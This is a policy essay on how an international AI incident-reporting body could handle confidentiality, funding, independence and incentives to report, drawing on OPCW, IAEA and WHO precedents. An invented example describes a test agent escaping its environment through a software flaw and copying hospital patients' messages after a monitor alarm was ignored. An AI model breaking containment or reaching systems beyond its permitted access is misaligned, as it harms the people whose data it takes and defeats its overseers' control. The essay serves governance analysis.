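Disputes between a member country and the organisation over a breach go to a commission of 20 people, four from each of five world regions. The commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, recommends a non-binding solution. Two countries in dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding decision. Companies and employees cannot bring a case.

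### The Douma leaks

The hardest public test of these rules followed a suspected chemical attack on 7 April 2018 that killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, Syria. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

Two months later, a website run by critics of the investigation published an internal paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He argued that someone had probably placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand, which implied that rebels had staged the attack. In October Brendan Whelan, a former inspector who had worked on the investigation, presented documents to a sympathetic panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks began publishing documents from the investigation the next month.

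Whelan and Henderson argued that the OPCW had ignored evidence that did not fit its conclusion. Whelan was the main author of a draft of more than 100 pages, from which the OPCW published a 34-page interim report. In a leaked email quoted by The Jordan Times, "Alex" complained that the report misrepresented the facts. The final report did not mention Henderson's assessment, and he later suggested at a United Nations meeting that there might have been no chemical attack. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) reports that Whelan's supporters alleged that debate within the team was systematically suppressed.

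The organisation replied that neither man had seen most of the evidence. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, after Henderson had stopped helping and Whelan's contract had ended. Three outside experts had studied the cylinders, and Whelan had agreed to the interim report in writing. Fernando Arias, the director-general, denied that the two were whistleblowers. He called them people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" (Daily Herald, 2020).

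Later evidence supports the OPCW's account of the attack. A separate OPCW team investigated for nearly two years and concluded in 2023 that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The investigative website Bellingcat and other independent experts reviewed the leaked papers and found they did not undermine the final report, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports.

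The confidentiality system did less well. Henderson gave university professors a USB drive that he said held only public information, but it contained Highly Protected documents and images. He also exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account and showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and the drive, but could not find out who gave the paper to the website. The OPCW responded with more training and a review of its rules. Training would hardly have stopped Henderson, who contacted outsiders after his team leader told him not to. Computers that block copying to USB drives would have been a bigger obstacle.

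The OPCW also mishandled the punishment. It censured Whelan in 2020, and he appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he originally sought. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) points out that the judges did not rule on what happened in Douma. Whelan (2026) says the ruling corrected an injustice but accepts that it was not an absolute win.

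According to ScheerPost's *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026), which takes Whelan's side, the OPCW admitted during the case that it had concealed advice from German experts. Hiding the experts' names was normal, because the OPCW keeps its consultants anonymous to protect them. Leaving out the substance of relevant advice would be more serious, but when an organisation does not show how it reached its conclusions, outsiders find it hard to tell which happened. Al-Bab strongly rejects the claim that the attack was staged, but it also blames this lack of transparency for making it easier for activists to invent their own explanations.

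A rule like one at the World Health Organization (WHO) might have helped. Members of the expert committee that reviews WHO's health regulations may attach a signed dissent to the committee's report, under Article 52 in the text WHO circulated. If the OPCW had published a short version of Henderson's argument in 2019 with its reasons for rejecting it, the leak would have revealed much less. Russia, Syria's main ally, would probably still have used the dissent as propaganda, but readers would have had the OPCW's reply in the same document. An AI body should let its investigators attach signed dissents to its reports.

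Member governments can also misuse confidential reports. In April 2018 Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, quoted from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England. The laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and Lavrov suggested that this was the poison. The OPCW had to explain that the BZ came from a control sample included to check the laboratory's work. A government could similarly quote one alarming line from an AI evaluation out of context, so the receiving body should be ready to publish the missing context within hours. It would also need good defences against hackers. The day before Lavrov's speech, the Dutch authorities had caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wifi from a nearby car park.

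### When the IAEA and WHO may disclose a report

The IAEA's confidentiality rules for nuclear inspections are older than the OPCW's. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) discussed them among the precedents when the chemical treaty was still a draft. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, the agency may share specific information only with its governing board and with staff who need it for their work. It may publish summaries about nuclear material if the board decides to and the countries directly concerned agree. A country can also ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its premises instead of sending it to Vienna.

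These rules protect plant designs better than they protect politically important reports. News agencies regularly obtain the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran soon after board members receive them. An AI body should expect anything it sends to dozens of governments to leak in the same way.

WHO has to warn countries about outbreaks, so it needs more freedom to disclose. Article 11 of the International Health Regulations tells it to send governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But when a government has reported an outbreak officially, WHO may not make the report generally available to other countries until one of these conditions applies:

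- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country cannot carry them out.
- Travel or trade makes immediate international measures necessary.

WHO must consult the affected country about disclosure but doesn't need its consent. Once WHO has informed other countries, it may also inform the public if the event is already public knowledge and people need an authoritative account.

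The four conditions protect information that governments provide. They do not mention reports from newspapers or doctors, so a government that reports first gains some control over what WHO tells others. An AI body could offer the same advantage with different conditions. It might share a report once attackers are using the reported flaw, the incident has reached a second country, or the developer has failed to contain it. Waiting for a formal emergency declaration would often take too long.

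Article 45 requires countries to keep health information about identifiable people confidential if they receive it from WHO or another country. They may disclose it when this is essential to managing a health risk, but must not use more than they need or keep it longer than necessary. People can ask WHO for the data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. Chatbot users would need similar rights, but most would never know that their conversations were in an incident report. The developer should therefore have to tell them, unless this would interfere with a criminal investigation.

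### Confidential reports and public lessons

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the AI industry's most detailed proposal for confidential reporting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced it on 4 August. The foundation, which supports open-source software, is a lead member of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Alliance members Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the exchange would accept reports of security incidents, misbehaviour by agents, and near misses.

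SAFE would analyse the reports in confidence, warn affected organisations and look for recurring failures. It could then publish tests, detection rules and advice for anyone to use. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the proposed deadlines would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. Members could withhold details from the public for security, legal or investigative reasons.

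OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the alliance when it published the draft. Unless they joined, the exchange would receive reports of their incidents mainly from victims such as Hugging Face.

The draft takes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, the pilot and former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina describes reporting a mistake to the system. An air traffic controller had told him to stay out of the busy airspace around an airport, but another transmission drowned out part of the message, so it sounded like permission to enter. NASA keeps such reports confidential but publishes a database and safety bulletins, so other pilots can learn from the mistake without knowing who made it.

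Accascina wants AI reporting to follow the same principle, "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not alone decide what is safe to publish. Accascina worries that companies will otherwise treat damage to their reputation as a danger to the public.

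This is a good default, but it is harder to apply to AI than to aviation. A lesson from one of thousands of pilots reveals almost nothing about who reported it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so competitors could often guess the source of a detailed lesson. Sometimes sharing the lesson would itself be dangerous, as when a model has found a new way to attack common software. The body would then have to wait to share it until the software's maker had released a fix.

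A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised another objection in a comment on the article. Pilots report partly because they gain limited immunity, and controllers can see aircraft on radar anyway, but an AI body would depend on companies to volunteer evidence. Accascina agreed this was a good point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. Confidentiality removes one reason to stay silent, but a company that expects nobody to find out still has little reason to report.

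### What each protection costs

**Tiered access** gives each group only the details it needs, much as Thurnherr proposed for evaluation results. It takes fairly few resources, but staff have to prepare several versions of each report, and the shorter ones can be too vague to act on. For example, a contact point told only of "a flaw in backup software" cannot tell its hospitals what to switch off.

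It also gives little protection when many offices receive a warning. Suppose each national contact point has a 1% chance of leaking a particular warning before a fix is ready, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18% if 20 offices receive the warning, and about 85% if 190 do. The body should therefore send such warnings first to the countries in danger, and leave out anything that would do serious harm if it leaked.

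**Secure reading rooms** let people examine documents without taking copies. The OPCW can already release information for the length of a meeting or show it on a screen. Reading rooms suit transcripts of biological tests, which few people need to see and nobody should take away. They are poorly suited to large collections. METR's three investigators needed AI agents to get through the records of the Hugging Face attack, so a reading room would need computers with similar tools. Visitors would also spend days travelling, and some governments have no specialist to send.

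**Aggregation** combines many reports into totals. It is useful for finding trends but hides the causes of individual incidents. When few companies report, a total may also reveal each company's numbers. If two developers report nine failures in total, the one that had four knows that the other had five. With three developers, each learns only the combined total of the other two. The body should publish a total only if at least three developers contributed. Otherwise, it should delay publication or broaden the category. Even with three or more contributors, if the body reported that one frontier model had been stolen, people would try to identify the company.

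**Storage by national institutes** keeps most evidence in the country where the incident happened. The OPCW's annex allows some documents to stay with a national authority, and some plans and photographs to stay locked at the plant. A hacker who broke into the international body would find much less. But investigators would depend on a government for access, and that government might be protecting its own company. The institute could at least give the body a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The body could later detect tampering, but it could not use the hash to force the institute to open a file or to recover a deleted one.

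Local storage also makes it harder to match evidence from different companies. A server address, for example, linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. The best compromise is for the international body to hold a short file with dates, software names and server addresses, while an institute stores the transcripts. Investigators could read the most dangerous transcripts at the institute.

### One incident in three versions

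In this invented example, a developer called Northlake tests an unreleased agent, Heron 2. On 3 March the agent uses an unknown flaw in VaultSync, a backup program, to leave its test environment. It enters a Lisbon hospital's appointment system and copies 212 patients' messages. An engineer tells the international body that a monitor had raised an alarm on 22 February and that a manager had let the test continue. Investigators ask Northlake for all its monitoring logs, a standard request after any escape, and find the alarm. VaultSync's maker expects to release a fix on 24 March.

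The body prepares three versions on 6 March.

| Detail | Investigators | National contact points | Public | Reasons for deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Northlake; Heron 2, test version 9 | Northlake; Heron 2 | "An AI developer" | Contact points can't use the version number; the public version omits the name until investigators confirm the facts |
| Victim | Hospital's name and server address | Name for Portugal only; "a hospital in Portugal" for others | "A hospital in Europe" | Other attackers could target the hospital before it has the fix |
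| Software flaw | The agent's exact commands | VaultSync's name and the feature to switch off | "A flaw in backup software"; name and fix to follow on 24 March | The commands would teach the attack; the name would tell attackers where to look |
| Stolen messages | Number and types, with three anonymised extracts | 212 messages about appointments | "Some patients' messages" | Extracts could identify patients; the exact number could identify the hospital if it announces the theft |
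| Hacking ability | 41 of 50 test tasks solved, with test conditions | Can find and use unknown flaws without help | Same as for contact points | The score would show rivals how capable an unreleased model is |
| Test environment | Network diagram | Test computers could reach the backup server | Advice to separate test computers from backup servers | The diagram is a trade secret and would help intruders; the advice replaces a description of Northlake's weak point |
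| Earlier alarm | Time of the alarm, the manager's name and the decision to continue | Alarm nine days earlier; test continued | Same as for contact points | Blaming the manager publicly would be premature, and the exact time could identify staff on duty |

None of the versions contains Heron 2's weights, the patients' names or the engineer's name, which stays in the separate file because even most investigators don't need it.

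The contact points' version names VaultSync because hospitals elsewhere have to protect themselves before 24 March. This is risky, and each extra recipient adds to the risk. If attackers start using the flaw before then, the body should publish the name at once, because secrecy would then mainly keep the information from defenders.

Northlake would probably most like to delete the earlier alarm. All three versions keep it because ignoring such an alarm is a mistake other developers could repeat. Publishing it is also reasonably safe for the engineer, because the evidence comes from logs the body would have requested anyway.

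Before releasing the public version, an editor should compare it with what others have already published. If the hospital announces on 7 March that an AI agent has stolen patients' messages, readers can connect the two accounts. Removing the hospital's name would then achieve little, and the body should concentrate on protecting the patients.

### When secrecy hides negligence

Companies often have good commercial or legal reasons to keep a failure quiet, and a confidentiality system lets them justify doing so in respectable terms. Northlake's lawyers could call the ignored alarm "commercially sensitive", and in one sense they would be right, because customers might leave if they knew about it.

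The OPCW forbids countries to use confidentiality to conceal violations of the treaty. But it needs a country's written consent to declassify information that the country supplied, and the information stays classified indefinitely if the country has set no end date. A government can therefore often keep an embarrassing document secret by taking no action.

An AI body should reverse that default. Each deletion should have a written reason and, unless it protects sources or users, an expiry date. The body should accept only specific reasons, such as an unpatched flaw, personal data, a source's safety or a genuine trade secret. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit should not qualify. An unpatched flaw might justify a few weeks of secrecy, and a training method might justify a few years.

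The company should not decide whether a reason is good enough, for the reason Accascina gives. The body's director should not make the final decision either, because secrecy can also hide the body's mistakes, such as a late warning. At the OPCW, the director-general supervises the confidentiality system and its audits, directs investigations of leaks and punishes staff. Arias had these powers during the Douma affair, while he was publicly defending the report that the leakers had attacked. Whelan eventually got an outside review, but it took about six years and covered only how the OPCW had treated him.

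A small panel outside the director's control would be a better reviewer. It could include a judge, a security engineer and an accident investigator, all with access to the full reports. Companies could appeal to the panel before publication, and victims, journalists and other governments could ask it to release more. The panel should also check a random sample of deletions each year, because people rarely appeal the removal of information they didn't know existed.

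## Keeping the receiving body independent

The chemical weapons treaty forbids the OPCW's staff to seek or take instructions from any government, but the United States still got the organisation's first head dismissed in 2002. Governments rarely need to give orders, because they can withhold money, replace the head, keep back information and equipment that the staff need, or insist on approving any public warning. An outsider can check a proposed body's founding documents and accounts for all four means of pressure, which is easier than judging whether its staff are impartial.

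### Money

WHO's income comes mainly from dues and voluntary contributions. Its members owe dues, formally called assessed contributions, which depend mainly on the size of their economies. Governments, foundations and others make the voluntary contributions and earmark most of them for particular purposes. According to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), dues supplied 19% of the money for the base budget, which excludes polio and emergency operations. WHO could spend another 23% as it saw fit, and donors had attached conditions to the remaining 58%.

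Those conditions left WHO's emergency work short of money. By March 2025, WHO had raised or expected 108% of its budget for universal health coverage but only 62% of its budget for health emergencies. An AI body could face a similar shortfall, because a developer would be more willing to sponsor a conference on testing methods than an investigation into its own escaped agent.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has said he wants an organisation that is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). The United States, the biggest donor until its recent departure, gave $1.284 billion in 2022–23 (Cullinan, 2026, *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*), which Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts at nearly a fifth of the budget. It announced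 its withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later without paying $260.6 million in dues for 2024–25, although its 1948 terms of membership required it to pay them first. WHO cut about 22% of its posts and reduced its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

WHO's members had already begun a remedy in 2022, when they agreed to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31. WHO (2025) announced the second of two 20% increases. Members still have to approve three more increases, in 2027, 2029 and 2031, according to WHO (2026).

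China now owes WHO more in dues than any other member. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a draft scale for 2026, puts its dues at $137.8 million a year, or about $276 million over the two-year budget. If China left, WHO would lose 6.6% of its base budget. China has also promised $500 million over five years, but Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, found it unclear whether that includes the higher dues. If the full $500 million is on top of dues, the loss would be about 11%. The lower figure is probably closer for now, since China's voluntary donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

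Higher dues would increase WHO's loss if China left. On the draft scale, the remaining members owe about $1.07 billion over two years, roughly a quarter of the base budget, and China owes roughly a quarter of those dues. (Anderson says dues cover 40% of the budget, which is hard to reconcile with the scale.) If dues covered half the budget and China's share of them stayed the same, its departure would cost WHO about 13% of the budget. So dues stop donors from choosing the work, but they don't protect an organisation if a large contributor leaves or doesn't pay.

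An AI body should therefore also take no more than 10% of its income from any one government or company, counting gifts in kind such as free computing. It should hold a reserve equal to a year's payments from its largest contributor. A small office could afford both rules. With a budget of $40 million a year, the reserve would be at most $4 million, and a few medium-sized countries could cover the lost payments if any member left.

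An endowment would be safer still, because donors can't take it back. A $1 billion fund that paid out 4% a year would yield the same $40 million, enough for 100 staff at $200,000 each and $20 million of computing. But governments find it much easier to promise annual payments than to hand over a lump sum, so capped dues are the more realistic choice.

### Appointing and dismissing the head

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. Members renewed his four-year term by acclamation in May 2000, a year early. In March 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked the organisation's Executive Council to call for his resignation. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records that 17 members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds. The United States then called a special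 session of all the member countries. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, with 48 of the 98 countries taking part voting in favour, 7 voting against and 43 abstaining.

The US government accused Bustani of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale, among other failings. Bustani has long maintained that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the US was building a case for war.

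Bustani took the OPCW to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which later also heard Brendan Whelan's case. In July 2003 the judges ruled the dismissal unlawful. Migalhas' *Afastamento ilegal* (2003) reproduces the full judgment, in which they reasoned that officials would be exposed to "pressures and to political change" if member states could dismiss a head whenever they liked. Members could remove a head for grave misconduct, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not had. He also alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed, but the judges did not rule on that because they had already found enough to decide the case.

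The ILO's Administrative Tribunal awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, less anything he had received on leaving the OPCW, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* treats the ruling as a landmark for the autonomy of international organisations. That is true in law, but the ruling came almost 15 months after the vote to dismiss him, when his successor had been in the job for about a year. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the country that had pushed for his dismissal got what it wanted. The OPCW paid the damages, so the cost fell on all its members.

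There is a case for giving members more freedom to dismiss a director than the judges did. As *Casenote* points out, the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. A director may be hopeless without being guilty of misconduct, and the OPCW argued that a loss of confidence in its head was itself a danger to the organisation. That argument is fair when nearly everyone has lost confidence in the director, but it would be dangerous as a general rule, because a large contributor could create grounds for dismissal just by refusing to cooperate.

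An AI body's founding agreement should require written charges, a hearing before outside judges and then the votes of two-thirds of all members, not just those present, to remove its head. Even two-thirds of the 98 countries that took part in the 2002 vote would have been 66, 18 more than the motion received. The procedure should be in place before anyone needs it. WHO has operated since 1948, yet the agenda for its 2025 assembly still included how to handle allegations against its directors-general.

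A director who wants a second term has reason to avoid upsetting the governments that will vote on it. Limiting directors to a single term of six or seven years removes that reason. It also means keeping a mediocre director for longer, but the added independence seems worth it.

### The right to raise an alarm

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The International Health Regulations set out the steps:

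1. The director-general judges that an event may be extraordinary, may endanger other countries by spreading and may need a coordinated response.
2. The director-general consults the affected country and calls an emergency committee of outside experts, including at least one whom that country nominates.
3. The country presents its views, and the committee gives its advice.
4. The director-general decides, and is free to ignore the advice.

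Member countries have no vote on whether the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international health emergency, but they can still influence the decision, as they did over Ebola in 2014. In June of that year, WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the West African governments concerned, according to internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained. WHO declared the emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths, and an outside review called the delay unjustifiable.

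The committee for the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, given that there was no intermediate level of alert. Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited. The committee supported a declaration when it met again on 30 January, and he made it the same day. Between the two meetings, confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to about 7,800.

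Two reviews in 2021 drew different lessons. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting, so the alarm could have come a week earlier. It was more critical of what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month in which too many countries waited to see what would happen. The committee that reviewed the regulations proposed a lower level of warning for events that fall short of an emergency. In 2024, members instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency".

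Tedros used his discretion more boldly in July 2022, when he declared mpox an emergency although nine members of the committee opposed a declaration and six supported it.

Letting member states decide whether to issue a warning would have advantages. A warning can drive away a country's tourists or a company's customers, and a director does not answer to voters. Governments may also be readier to act on a warning they voted for, and the main failure of February 2020 was that governments did not act on the warning they had.

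Letting member countries vote on findings can delay a warning and give influence to countries with reason to block it. At the IAEA, staff report their findings and a board of 35 countries decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The agency's head reported Iran's concealed nuclear work in November 2003. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, 27 months after the agency head's report. Some of the delay allowed time for negotiations, which may have been sensible for a programme that would take years to produce a weapon. AI incidents can unfold much faster. OpenAI's agents entered and left Hugging Face's systems within three days. On AI, the United States and China have the most reason to vote against a warning, and they are also the countries other governments would least like to vote against.

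One compromise is to stop the accused country from blocking a finding on its own. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, recommends the method of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments of each other by "consensus minus one". The country under review can object without stopping the report, but the report is blocked if another member also objects.

A better division of powers would separate warnings from penalties. The director of an AI body should be able to warn countries without anyone else's approval, after giving the company and its government a short time to reply. A committee of experts should advise the director within a day and publish its votes and reasons. Member states could withdraw a warning by a two-thirds majority, and only they could bind a government or punish a company. The body also needs several levels of warning, because a director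 whose only option is a full alarm will usually wait too long to raise it.

### Knowledge, computing power and access

A well-funded and well-protected body could still be unable to do its job if all its information came from AI companies. When the UN Security Council met to discuss AI in 2026, the chief executives of AI companies briefed it. According to IPS Journal, the one speaker from outside the industry, apart from countries' representatives, was Yoshua Bengio.

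Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and its rules for choosing members are fairly good. Candidates answer an open call, the secretary-general proposes 40 of them, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so neither the United States nor any one company can dominate the membership.

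The rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, but the resolution bars only employees of the UN system, so someone who works for an AI developer can serve. Disclosure may be enough for a panel that summarises published research, because other scientists can read the same papers and object. It would not be enough for a body whose members read one company's incident reports and could pass what they learn to another company.

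The panel's job is to assess existing research and report once a year without prescribing policy. Its mandate gives it no right to company data, so developers can refuse its requests for unpublished results. A receiving body with the same mandate would learn about most incidents from news coverage.

Access to models therefore has to come from national law, at least in the countries where frontier developers are based or sell their products. A body that relied on agreements with companies would be in METR's position at OpenAI, where the company agreed to the questions and the dates. One that relied on a single government could lose its access suddenly, as Britain's institute briefly did. The law should specify how soon after a serious incident the body gets access and what it may see, such as logs and a working copy of the model on the developer's own computers.

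Countries inspected by the IAEA may reject individual inspectors without giving a reason. In September 2023 Iran used this right to bar about a third of the agency's most experienced experts on its nuclear programme. To prevent this in AI evaluation, a company should be able to object to an evaluator only by showing someone outside the company that the evaluator has a conflict of interest.

Computing power is easier to obtain, because the receiving body can rent it. The body should use more than one provider, because the largest have a stake in frontier AI developers.

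Independent staff are scarce, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or own shares in one. The receiving body can't rely on experts on six-month loan from companies, because the work is permanent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that progress will depend partly on independent evaluation and on institutions that can keep risk models up to date.

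### Rules on conflicts of interest

A body that receives AI reports should publish its advisers' names and interests when it appoints them. Secrecy about advisers damaged trust in WHO during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when it withheld the names of its emergency committee's members for over a year to shield them from lobbying. In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* reported that some of the experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. A later review criticised the secrecy but found no sign that companies had influenced WHO's decisions. By then many people had concluded that WHO had exaggerated the danger to sell medicine.

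Money from companies needs stricter rules than disclosure alone. The simplest rule is to accept no voluntary gifts from developers, including free use of their models. If the body needs income from the industry, governments can collect a levy set by a fixed formula and pass it on to the body, so that no company can cut its payment in response to a harsh report. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees that drug companies must pay, and it still rejects some drugs. Critics worry that an agency funded this way comes to see the companies as its customers, which is a reason to keep even compulsory industry money below half of the budget.

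A cooling-off period is a gap between working for a company and judging it, in either order. A long, general ban would do an AI body more harm than good, because knowledge of frontier models becomes outdated within a year or two. Suppose the body has 20 evaluators, 12 of whom worked for four developers within the past two years, three at each. Excluding all 12 would leave eight evaluators, while keeping them only from their former employers' cases would leave at least 17 for any case.

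That narrower rule is better, with two additions. Evaluators should sell their shares in AI companies or, if the shares are hard to sell, put them in a trust they don't control. They should also wait at least a year before joining a developer they have evaluated. The body should pay them during that year if they can't find other work, because otherwise only people with savings could afford to take the job.

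An evaluator who tests the same company's models for years gets to know its staff and starts to accept their explanations. Rotating evaluators addresses this. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, which keeps them from becoming too comfortable but also loses experience. An AI body could keep people for longer and move them between companies. The lead evaluator for each developer might change every two years, while one junior colleague stays on to remember what the company promised last time. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so evaluators would return to the same company fairly soon. The body should therefore also occasionally ask a national institute to repeat a test from scratch.

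### Would the major powers ignore it?

The most serious objection to keeping the body independent is that the major powers will ignore a body they can't control. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. It has also left WHO. On this view, the 48 countries that voted to remove the OPCW's head in 2002 helped the organisation, because it lost one official but kept a major contributor, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013.

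No one can know what the United States would have done if Bustani had stayed. But complying with a major donor's wishes doesn't reliably keep its support. WHO accommodated the United States, its largest donor, for decades, and the United States still withdrew.

WHO has also kept working without the United States. In spring 2026 hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. South Africa confirmed the virus, Britain notified WHO and other countries, and Spain took the passengers off in Tenerife with WHO's help. This is WHO's own account, but the sequence of events is on record. An AI body would have a harder time. South Africa could identify the virus without American help, but an AI body without American cooperation would have to rely on victims, insiders and regulators in large markets such as the EU.

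Belfield makes a more ambitious proposal, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would give countries that need to buy chips a strong reason to join. But it would do little to bind the United States, the member the agency would most need to influence, because the United States controls much of the chip supply through its export rules and would in effect decide whether the agency's certificates were worth anything.

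The body does need the United States and China as members, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean they need a veto. The IAEA's board always has seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and none of them can block a decision alone. An AI body could likewise guarantee each of the two countries a seat, early notice of warnings that concern its companies, and a published right of reply. A government can reasonably want those things. But if the two countries could sack the director or edit a finding, the body's reports would be worthless to everyone else, and before long to the two countries as well, since neither would believe a report that the other could have rewritten.

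If the United States or China refuses to join without a veto, it would be better to start with the willing countries and leave seats open than to grant the veto, because a veto in a founding treaty is almost impossible to remove later.

### A checklist for judging a proposed body

Few bodies will pass every test below. Outsiders should worry most about a body that fails the tests on dismissal, warnings or access, because good rules elsewhere can't make up for those failures.

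| Question | Where to look | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much comes from the largest payer? | Accounts, including gifts in kind | At most 10% of income |
| Could the body carry on if that payer stopped? | Reserves | Yes, for at least a year |
| Can donors choose what their money investigates? | Funding agreements | No |
| How can members dismiss the head? | Founding agreement | Written charges, an independent hearing, then two-thirds of all members |
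| Can the head seek a second term? | Founding agreement | No; one term of six or seven years |
| Who can issue a warning? | Rules of procedure | The head, without the consent of the company or country concerned |
| Do expert advisers publish their votes, reasons and interests? | Website | Yes, with interests published on appointment |
| Must developers provide logs and access to models? | National laws | Yes, by a deadline and with penalties |
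| Can a company choose or reject its evaluators? | Access agreements | Only by proving a conflict of interest |
| What must evaluators give up? | Staff rules | Shares in AI companies, cases about former employers, and jobs at developers they evaluated for at least a year |
| Has the body published anything its largest payer disliked? | Its reports, after two or three years | Yes, and the head kept the job |

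## Getting governments and companies to report

A company or government that knows of an incident and cares only about its own interests will report it if it expects reporting to do it less harm than staying silent. The expected harm from reporting is the damage from consequences such as lawsuits and lost customers, minus any benefit. The expected harm from staying silent is the damage it would suffer if found out, multiplied by the chance of that happening.

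In a hypothetical example, reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million and bring $5 million in benefits, for a net cost of $45 million. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes the incident, which would cost the developer $150 million, including lawsuits. The expected cost of silence is therefore $30 million, which is less than the net cost of reporting, so the developer stays silent.

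Each measure below changes one number, and any one of them would be enough to change the decision.

| Measure | What changes | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $45m | $30m | Stay silent |
| Protection from fines | Cost of reporting falls from $50m to $30m | $25m | $30m | Report |
| Outside information and inspections | Chance of exposure rises from 20% to 40% | $45m | $60m | Report |
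| Heavier penalty for concealment | Cost of exposure rises from $150m to $250m | $45m | $50m | Report |
| Warnings and help for those who report | Benefit rises from $5m to $25m | $25m | $30m | Report |

Penalties achieve little when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure were 1%, as it might be for a near miss inside a laboratory, exposure would have to cost more than $4.5 billion to make reporting worthwhile. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so a developer there has more to fear from customers and other lawsuits than from the fine for not reporting.

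Few executives would write this calculation down, and they would have to guess most of the numbers. Some companies would report even at a loss because they think it is right, but a reporting system that works only for those companies will miss reports from the others.

### The Omicron travel bans

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on 24 November 2021. WHO commended South Africa and Botswana for their speed and transparency (Healthcare Purchasing News, *WHO issues advice for international traffic in relation to the Omicron variant*, 2021). Three days after the report, South Africa's foreign ministry responded to travel restrictions from several countries (DIRCO, *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*, 2021).

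WHO's regional director for Africa, Matshidiso Moeti, said such restrictions might slow the spread slightly but "place a heavy burden on lives and livelihoods", according to PBS's *WHO criticizes travel bans on southern African countries* (2021). The African Union (2021) called for an end to the bans and noted that laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had detected the variant at the same time. Britain, the first country to impose a ban, lifted it on 15 December. By then Omicron was the dominant strain there, according to the journal article *Omicron*. *Omicron* also records fears that the bans would discourage other countries from reporting.

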